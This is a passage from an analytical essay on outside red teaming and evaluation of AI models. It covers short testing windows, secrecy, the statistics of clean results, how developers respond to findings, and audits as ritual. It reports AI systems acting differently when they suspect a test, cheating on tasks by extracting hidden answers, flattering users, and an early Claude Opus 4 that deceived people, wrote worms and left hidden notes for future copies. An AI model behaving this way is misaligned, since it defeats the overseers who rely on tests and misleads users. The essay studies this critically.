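| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European code, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of the periods in the table is that long, although METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator was more than two weeks but no more than three. These figures don't directly confirm the Financial Times story, which was also about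 OpenAI's own staff, but nothing in them suggests that outsiders are getting months again.

An evaluator with too little time can refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected to need much longer to develop its experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's testing, and released the model. If Opus 4.6 later deceived its users, nobody could say that Apollo had vouched for it.

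The timing of a test matters as well as its length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Meta had its outside tests done before broad internal use. In *Organization Matters*, eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before public release.

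Testing that late, as "the last pass", gives managers a reason to hope the testers fail. On the fifth day of one exercise, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another red team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors, and the team's furious superiors ordered it to stop attacking. A manager who gives such an order has chosen not to know about the remaining flaws, so the testers weren't careless in missing them.

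### Secrecy and pay

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report. Both sides understood informally that the review was only to check for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

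OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests, though it checks summaries with the evaluators for accuracy. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for such reporting, and only three of their six cases had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had provoked.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak can help criminals and companies have trade secrets to protect. But secrecy also makes blame hard to assign. When a model hurts someone, outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed the flaw or reported it months ago and aren't allowed to say so.

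A more familiar worry is that paid assessors may favor the company that pays them. OpenAI offers its outside assessors money and free use of its models, Google DeepMind pays for evaluations, and both say that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Even unpaid experts can have something to lose, because early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues admit.

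Bounties reverse the incentive, giving people a strong reason to find a flaw but none to document a careful search that found nothing. In 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions, with smaller rewards for partial success at its discretion. If nobody claims the prize, the model may be robust, or the best attackers may not have tried because they had better-paid work.

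### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the developer has made all these choices well. The testing firm puts 10,000 medical questions to the chatbot and doesn't get a single dangerous answer. The chatbot may still give one occasionally. If it fails in a proportion p of conversations, independently each time, the chance of getting through n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result, set that chance at 5 per cent:

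(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, 100 million conversations would produce 30,000 dangerous answers.

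The figure of 30,000 dangerous answers is an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. The test gives no reason to expect that many, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to 100 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations would take three million clean trials.

A large test can also include only a small sample of questions in a particular language. If 9,900 of the questions were in English and 100 in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese is about 3 per cent, which is a hundred times weaker than the bound for the whole test. If none were in Portuguese, the test sets no bound for Portuguese. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the software that checks the answers detects only four in every five dangerous ones, the 30,000 becomes 37,500.

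A firm that reports 10,000 clean trials is truthfully describing its test. The claim that the chatbot is safe goes further, and the developer is responsible for defending it.

### Why attacks are not a sample of real use

The 3/n rule works only if the trials resemble real use, as a random sample of customers' conversations would. Red teamers instead choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. In one respect this makes a clean result more reassuring than the formula implies, because a model that withstands 10,000 clever attacks may fail very rarely with ordinary customers.

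But testers can also miss whole kinds of failure. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. A developer learns little more from ten thousand variations on one trick than from a handful. Testers also may not write the way customers do. A customer with a sore back may call her blood thinner "the little pink pill", and an expert who always types "warfarin" won't find out how the chatbot responds to that. Few of the testers in *Organization Matters* used research on how people use the product.

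Failures in deployment aren't independent of each other. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can copy it within hours, so the failure rate in last month's test is a poor guide to how often the model will fail that day. For the worst harms, a rate may be the wrong measure altogether, because giving one capable person a workable recipe for a pathogen could be disastrous even if the model correctly refuses millions of other requests.

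Red teaming is much better at proving that a flaw exists, which takes only one successful attack, than at proving that none does. In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But a failed search shows only that particular testers, with the time and access they had, didn't find a flaw.

### Models that suspect a test

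Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how Anthropic looked for such awareness in its own models, using tools that read a model's internal states during simulated conversations. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't use the 43 per cent figure to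 judge how far to discount a good result.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When one extra line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. A tester who saw only the 7 per cent figure would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that line. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

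METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

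METR found some of the bad behaviour reassuring because it was easy to see and OpenAI had caught and reported it. A much cleaner result from future models might worry METR more, since the models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

Testers can't cure this by working harder. Developers know about the problem too: Anthropic published the 43 per cent itself.

### What testers carry

Red teaming can hurt the people who do it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe testers who have to imagine themselves as a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might try, and then read what the model produces. Some may suffer moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's conscience, even though they did it to protect others.

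Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has its own red teams. They concede that there is little research on these effects, and rely mainly on a comparison with social media moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after viewing violent and abusive posts. They also question whether the organisers of the DEF CON event were right to take it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call, since people may avoid a therapist out of embarrassment or because they don't realise they need one.

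Interviews in *Organization Matters* support some of these fears. Most companies offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said staff had to look after their own mental health. At another company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

Many testers also have little job security. Gillespie and colleagues see companies shifting the work to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers have weaker protections and few prospects of promotion. Some experts receive prestige or free use of the model instead of money. Interns and junior testers are also in a weak position to tell senior engineers that their product isn't ready. In the Chinese interviews, one red team consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing seventeen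 senior engineers.

Speaking up can also be legally risky. Employees who raise a concern in public may breach a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not be free to refuse an assignment. Meta's bounty programme gives independent researchers some protection, but only if they act in good faith and comply fully with its terms.

Testers have little influence over the release. Feffer and colleagues suspect that, because of conflicts of interest, internal teams may never recommend blocking a model, while outside teams that might recommend it usually can't enforce it. In all six cases they studied, testers found problems, but no developer decided against releasing the model.

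## What developers do with the findings

Outsiders usually learn what testers found from the developer. The main public record is the system card, also called a model card or model report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these documents and found that 68 per cent were internal. A system card is therefore mostly a company's account of its own testing. It can still be good evidence about blame, because it records what the company knew when it released the model and sometimes what the company did in response.

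### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) thanks the testers by name and adds that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". This disclaimer protects the testers from the assumption that they approved the release. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to shift responsibility to them, because it attributes the plans to OpenAI.

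In the card, OpenAI showed some of what the testing had changed by printing an early version's answers to dangerous prompts beside the launch version's. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version made suggestions and the launch version refused.

The card also contained advice that OpenAI didn't take. OpenAI had asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the danger. OpenAI released the model without waiting and published the prediction with it, so anyone who thinks the release was reckless can see that OpenAI was responsible.

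OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the revision, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but a model may do well on tests that resemble its training without behaving well elsewhere. People who read the card before the revision had less help in judging the results.

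OpenAI sounded more confident in a shorter safety overview, which called Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this claim on how the two models handled difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. The comparison may well be accurate, but a model can be safer than its predecessor without being safe enough to release. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that Astra was safe enough, and the comparison doesn't show how they decided.

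In 2026, Anthropic published facts that weaken its own case, including Apollo Research's refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested. The Apollo disclosure is more useful than OpenAI's 2023 disclaimer because it identifies one evaluator and explains why its approval was missing. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less helpful in this respect because it left out the small changes the company made after its last safety tests.

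### The update that felt off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. This behaviour, which the industry calls sycophancy, can be dangerous when the user is angry, deluded or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in a post on 2 May called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

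Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were mainly worried about its tone and style. This was not red teaming in the strict sense, because the testers were chatting with the model rather than attacking it, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to act on an unwelcome finding. It launched the new version because users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

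The users' reaction was poor evidence about sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers' unease may have been the best warning available, and a few follow-up questions might have turned it into a finding.

The testers deserve little blame, if any. They could have been more specific, but they noticed something the test scores didn't show, and they told the company. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because it didn't know exactly what was wrong and can't cancel a launch every time an employee has a vague misgiving. But it could have postponed the update long enough to find out what the testers had noticed. Nothing in its account suggests that a short delay would have done much harm.

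OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was a matter of judgment and the metrics looked good. It also openly acknowledged overruling its testers. But it wrote "we" throughout, so readers can't tell which of its managers made the decision. Courts may eventually learn more, because people have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o.

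The account also came after the public had noticed the problem. If the flattery had been a little subtler, the company would probably not have disclosed the testers' comments.

### Advice against a release

The warning about Claude Opus 4 was much more explicit. Apollo Research tested an early version for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the people in charge would not approve of. The model deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against releasing this version, even for use inside Anthropic. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

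Anthropic included the advice in its Claude 4 system card when it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its own staff had noticed a related problem, that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (the text a business gives a model before customers use it). Anthropic traced this partly to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out, and changed the training of later versions. It wrote that it expected the change to have fixed the deception Apollo saw, but had not confirmed this.

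Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply ignore Apollo. But Apollo had not cleared the final model either. If the final model had gone on to deceive its users in the same way, Anthropic would have had to explain why it launched the model before confirming that the fix worked. It did have other evidence, including its own long alignment assessment, and whether that was enough is a question about Anthropic's judgment.

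The card gave readers what they needed to ask that question, though external evaluations filled only two of its 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Anthropic handled the finding better than OpenAI had handled its testers' concerns a month earlier, but Anthropic's task was easier because Apollo had described the behaviour in detail and made a clear recommendation. OpenAI's testers had given it only an impression, which is much easier for a busy manager to dismiss. Testers can't make a developer listen, but a detailed report makes it harder for the developer to claim later that it misunderstood.

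### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

No finding stopped a release in the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. However, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

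Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. OpenAI clearly did make it, so it deserves the praise for holding the model back, just as it would have deserved the blame for releasing it.

The case is weaker evidence about the influence of outside testers, because the model failed OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders also can't easily tell where "the bar" was. If a slightly less deceptive model had passed, they would have had to trust that OpenAI had set the bar in the right place.

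### How often developers respond in public

Three well-known cases are too few to show what developers usually do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues sorted the findings of 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, the most advanced models of their time, for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

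| Findings | Number | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria set in advance |
| No documented response | 154 | Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response |

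The 154 findings without a response make up 86 per cent of the 179. Developers had documented a response to the other 25.

Under the strict definition of a response, the company had to publicly describe a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attribute it explicitly. A general promise to take safety seriously would not count. A detailed explanation of why a finding was harmless apparently wouldn't count either, since it isn't a mitigation.

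A developer may therefore have acted on many of the 154 findings. It might fix a jailbreak quickly but not disclose the fix, because a description could help other attackers. It might also retrain a model for several reasons at once and solve the problem without recording which report prompted the work. Developers also publish mitigations without linking them to any evaluator. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI discussed this restriction alongside an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, so an evaluator who had recommended the same restriction could not cite the announcement as evidence that OpenAI had acted on the recommendation.

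Still, to have acted on even half of the 179 findings, developers would have had to deal with at least 65 of the 154 without leaving a public record that met the definition. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it happened.

The study also covers only published reports. Contractors and invited experts often report to the developer in private, and the unease about GPT-4o would not have appeared in the sample if OpenAI hadn't described it. Developers may respond more to private findings, because they asked for them and often receive them before a launch, when changes are easier. But private findings may also be easier to ignore. The 86 per cent figure doesn't show which is true, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often developers ignore their own red teams.

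The figure measures accountability better than moral responsibility. A developer that quietly removes a danger has done its duty to users as well as one that publicizes the fix, and it doesn't deserve blame for the danger afterwards. But the evaluator can't test an undisclosed fix, and users can't ask whether it was good enough.

Governments rarely forced companies to respond. The researchers documented that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, inspired by those in industries such as food and transport.

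### What the reports leave out

Even when a developer publishes a result, readers may not be able to tell what it means. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and the developers published them before STREAM existed. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently. All three then settled their disagreements and invited the companies to object.

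The researchers used 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight of them, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests usually did much worse than the reports combined. The best-reported test for Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

Some of the gaps could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virology experiments, using a format in which the model had to pick one correct answer. It scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which had developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier version had apparently missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill, and a reader could easily have concluded from it that o3 posed no more danger than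 o1. This wasn't deception, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of that test. Most people would find the scores worrying only when they saw the comparison with experts. Anthropic reported results from a private 33-question test on biological weapons without printing a sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned an attack.

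None of the reports specified concretely what evidence would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and this unmet criterion is especially important for judging responsibility. If a company announces before a test that it will hold back a model that scores above a certain threshold, and then releases one that does, everyone can see that the release was a choice. If it announces no threshold, it can find almost any score acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether that is a sincere judgment or an excuse.

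Reed and colleagues left red teaming out of their comparison because STREAM doesn't yet cover it. Reports may have improved since 2025, but other evidence suggests that they often lack detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published test results and identified 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers supplied 0.0 per cent of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders 16.6 per cent. For 98 per cent of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result.

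Reports can also omit half of a comparison. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. A developer that publishes only the results with safeguards may be relying heavily on a filter and not disclosing how the model behaves without it.

Independent reports have gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval, although it drew on confidential information. The published version still lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark every omission. The paper suggests that developers could publish replies to such reports, naming the recommendations they plan to adopt, the people responsible and the expected dates.

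OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends that outside evaluators report which claim and which version of the system they tested, how much computing power they used, and how they checked for misleading results. This is good advice, given how much METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether METR counted cheating as success.

But in the playbook, OpenAI doesn't ask developers to explain what they did with the results. It describes how the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden cyberattack material in response to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI discusses this as a lesson in choosing realistic testing tools and doesn't mention whether it fixed the flaw, though it may have reported a fix elsewhere.

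### The man who oversaw the reports

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He objected to its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted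 AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It could cite GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled days before. It also said it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

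The reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, since a company can cancel one launch and still rush the others. The GPT-4o update illustrates what worried Robinson. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, but only after it had tried the model on the public. Correcting a model after release may be tolerable when the problem is flattery and the company can withdraw the update. It is much worse when the model might help someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the model doesn't take back instructions it has already given.

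Robinson is only one former employee, and others at OpenAI may judge its culture differently. In the press accounts of his essay, he doesn't accuse the company of falsifying its safety reports. If the reports were accurate, his complaint is more troubling for people who rely on them, because a company can report its tests truthfully and still make a careless decision. A system card can list every test and score without mentioning that managers had one weekend to read them. Developers who follow STREAM would state how long they had to interpret the results before release and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. This information would help readers judge whether Robinson was right.

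### When a report hides a choice

Suppose testers found the flaw that led the medical chatbot to tell a woman taking warfarin that she could also take ibuprofen. The developer could write in its system card that independent pharmacists had red-teamed the chatbot and that it gave 40 per cent fewer dangerous answers than the previous version. Both statements might be true, but the woman would not learn from them that someone had reported the flaw, or that an executive had known about it and launched the chatbot anyway.

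The developer could instead write that testers had found the chatbot sometimes approved ibuprofen for people on blood thinners, that engineers had reduced the problem without eliminating it, and that the chief executive had accepted the remaining risk because most users would benefit. This would be embarrassing, and the woman's lawyer would certainly quote it, but it would also let her challenge the actual reason for the release, while the first version leaves her arguing about the pharmacists' competence.

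Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 is close to the second version. It describes the finding, the model version Apollo tested, the attempted fix and the remaining doubt, but not who decided the doubt was acceptable. OpenAI explained its decision about GPT-4o better, but only after users had complained. OpenAI's short overview of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the first version, although the full system card describes the limits of the tests more openly.

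A developer can disclose that testers found a working jailbreak or the steps for growing a pathogen without publishing either. It can describe the finding in general terms and have a trusted outsider confirm the details. The need to keep those details secret is no reason to conceal who approved the release or why.

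## How checking can become a ritual

A developer can report its tests truthfully and still run them mainly to have something to report. The accounting professor Michael Power described this danger in *The Audit Society* (1999), first published in 1997 with the subtitle *Rituals of Verification*. He asked why Britain had begun auditing its hospitals, schools and universities as well as its company accounts. He traced the change to political demands for accountability, and doubted that the new audits could deliver what politicians expected.

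### How an activity becomes a certificate

In Power's account, an organisation first has to make itself auditable by producing something an auditor can check. Good teaching is hard to inspect, so a university writes down course objectives, hands out questionnaires and files the minutes of meetings. Staff then start working in ways that produce good records.

In AI testing, the equivalent of the questionnaire is often the attack-success rate, the share of hostile prompts that get a forbidden answer. Suppose 40 of 1,000 prompts succeed (4 per cent) and managers set a target of 2 per cent. Engineers can reach it by blocking the 20 of the 40 that are easiest to recognise. But if criminals would have used the other 20, the model is about as dangerous as before.

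Next, the auditor examines the organisation's control system and little of the activity itself. No one can recheck every payment a bank makes, so auditors check whether the bank has sound procedures for checking payments. Reviewers can treat a developer's coverage list the same way. The list might have a row each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and medical advice, with a date, a team and a result. A reviewer could confirm that every row was complete without sending the model a prompt. The row for medical advice would look the same whether the testers had worked in twelve languages or only in English.

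Most people never see the work behind an auditor's opinion, and they value the opinion because it lets them stop worrying. A hospital might require any chatbot it buys to have been "red-teamed", and the supplier could truthfully tick the box without either side discussing what the red team found. In *Red Teaming AI* (2024), Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli warned that red teaming could become a "rubber stamp" for the industry's products unless its practices are concrete, transparent and independent.

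Finally, when an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required directors to evaluate their companies' internal financial controls and auditors to give an opinion on them. A developer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice about warfarin would probably add warfarin to its coverage list. This is sensible, just as a sycophancy test was an obvious addition after the GPT-4o update. But the next patient may be taking a different drug, and a longer list can make the developer more confident than it should be.

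Auditors still catch errors and fraud, and some audits fail simply because they are too small. Power describes a tendency, so how far any test has become a ritual has to be judged case by case.

### Where red teaming differs from an audit

The great advantage of red teaming over the audits Power criticised is that a red team tries to break the model itself, as if a financial auditor tried to steal the company's money. If a tester gets a recipe for nerve gas out of a model, the model has failed the test even if the procedures were excellent and the minutes complete.

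Red teamers can also find problems that nobody had thought to put on a list. Testers heard GPT-4o imitate their voices, for example, without having a checklist item for voice imitation. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive targets can take away testers' freedom to find such problems. The Chinese testers who each watched an assigned set of keywords had largely lost that freedom.

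Vigorous red teaming can also become part of an empty audit. Testers might spend a month finding serious flaws, and a reviewer might then confirm only that the testing took place. In that case, the review is the ritual, and the testers aren't to blame for it.

### Guarding against blame

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation as a result. He argued that accountants, doctors, teachers and government agencies were spending more effort on secondary risk.

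One of his examples is the student reference. Universities grew wary of writing anything that might cause trouble, so references became bland. Employers stopped trusting them and then hired consultants to look into applicants. Each university behaved reasonably from its own point of view, but together they ruined a useful source of information.

A red teamer can write the same kind of reference for a model. Suppose she strongly suspects that it gives bad drug advice to confused patients but has only two examples. She could describe both and say how worried she is, or she could write that the model "may in some circumstances produce outputs inconsistent with policy". The second version protects her. If someone is hurt, she can say she gave a warning, and if no one is hurt, nobody can accuse her of exaggerating. But an executive deciding whether to delay the launch would learn almost nothing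 from it.

Some caveats give readers useful information, even if they also protect the tester. Apollo Research protected itself by declining to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, but it also told readers that twelve days had been too short. A caveat that a tester would attach to any model, whatever the results, is much less useful.

Managers can protect themselves in the same way, by commissioning another round of tests just to have it on file. Power thinks internal control systems encourage this. As rules become more detailed, people worry more about being seen to break them and have less attention left for the original danger.

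He concedes that the two kinds of risk can coincide for an organisation whose reputation is its main asset. An AI company that fears a scandal may well make its chatbot safer. The two risks diverge when the company can protect its name more cheaply than it can protect its users, for example by adding a disclaimer.

Power doubted that changing liability law would do much, because defensive habits were already part of how organisations worked. He wanted the public to accept that a reasonable judgment can turn out badly, so that experts would state their opinions openly again. That tolerance would help the tester who has two worrying examples, but executives could abuse it by claiming it for a launch they had rushed. Power did not mean that professionals should stop answering for their work.

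### Offices without authority

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law banned discrimination but didn't make clear what a company had to do to comply. In *Working law*, Edelman argues that managers therefore did much to decide what the law meant in practice. Employers wrote policies, set up complaint procedures and appointed equal-opportunity officers.

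These offices and policies signalled respect for the law, and some of them helped. But companies often gave the officers no real authority to change anything. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation builds the visible structures the law seems to require but changes its behaviour little.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure without examining whether it worked. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

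This correlation doesn't prove that the structures misled the judges. Some employers with good procedures may also have treated their staff well, and a judge who already found a claim weak may have mentioned the complaints office as one more reason to reject it.

According to legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec's review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), symbolic compliance is encouraged by ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. AI safety has all three. There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and a growing number of firms sell advice on testing. If most developers hire a red team before each launch, regulators may come to regard hiring one as what a careful company does, regardless of what the team found or what the company did with the findings.

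Krieger and colleagues also summarise earlier research, which found that agreements with a federal agency setting goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. The agreements named a result, and someone outside the company could hold the company to it.

### Certified three weeks before the fire

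On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed about 260 workers. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for safe and decent working conditions. RINA had never visited the factory, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. Its subcontractor RI&CA, which the SA8000 accreditation body had not accredited, had carried out the audits in June and July.

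The factory's main customer was the German discount retailer KiK. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK said that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left", and that it had therefore placed its orders in good faith. RINA maintained that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that photographs taken after the fire showed substantially different conditions. But a man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came.

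If RINA is right, the certificate was out of date within two months, but if the worker is right, the auditors saw conditions staged for them. AI testers face the first problem when a developer changes a model after the tests, and the second when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

The ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* blames the incentives of the auditing business. The ECCHR, a German legal organisation that works with the victims' families, says suppliers want a cheap certificate and can look for a lenient auditor, while retailers demand certificates and press suppliers to lower their prices. The ECCHR is an advocate in the dispute, but an experiment on auditors' pay in India also suggests that such incentives matter.

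After the fire, the organisation behind SA8000 investigated the audit, temporarily stopped issuing certificates in Pakistan, and arranged unannounced fire inspections at the factories it had already certified there. This response fits Power's account of auditing, but the surprise visits were more than ritual because managers couldn't put up extinguishers just for an inspection they didn't know was coming.

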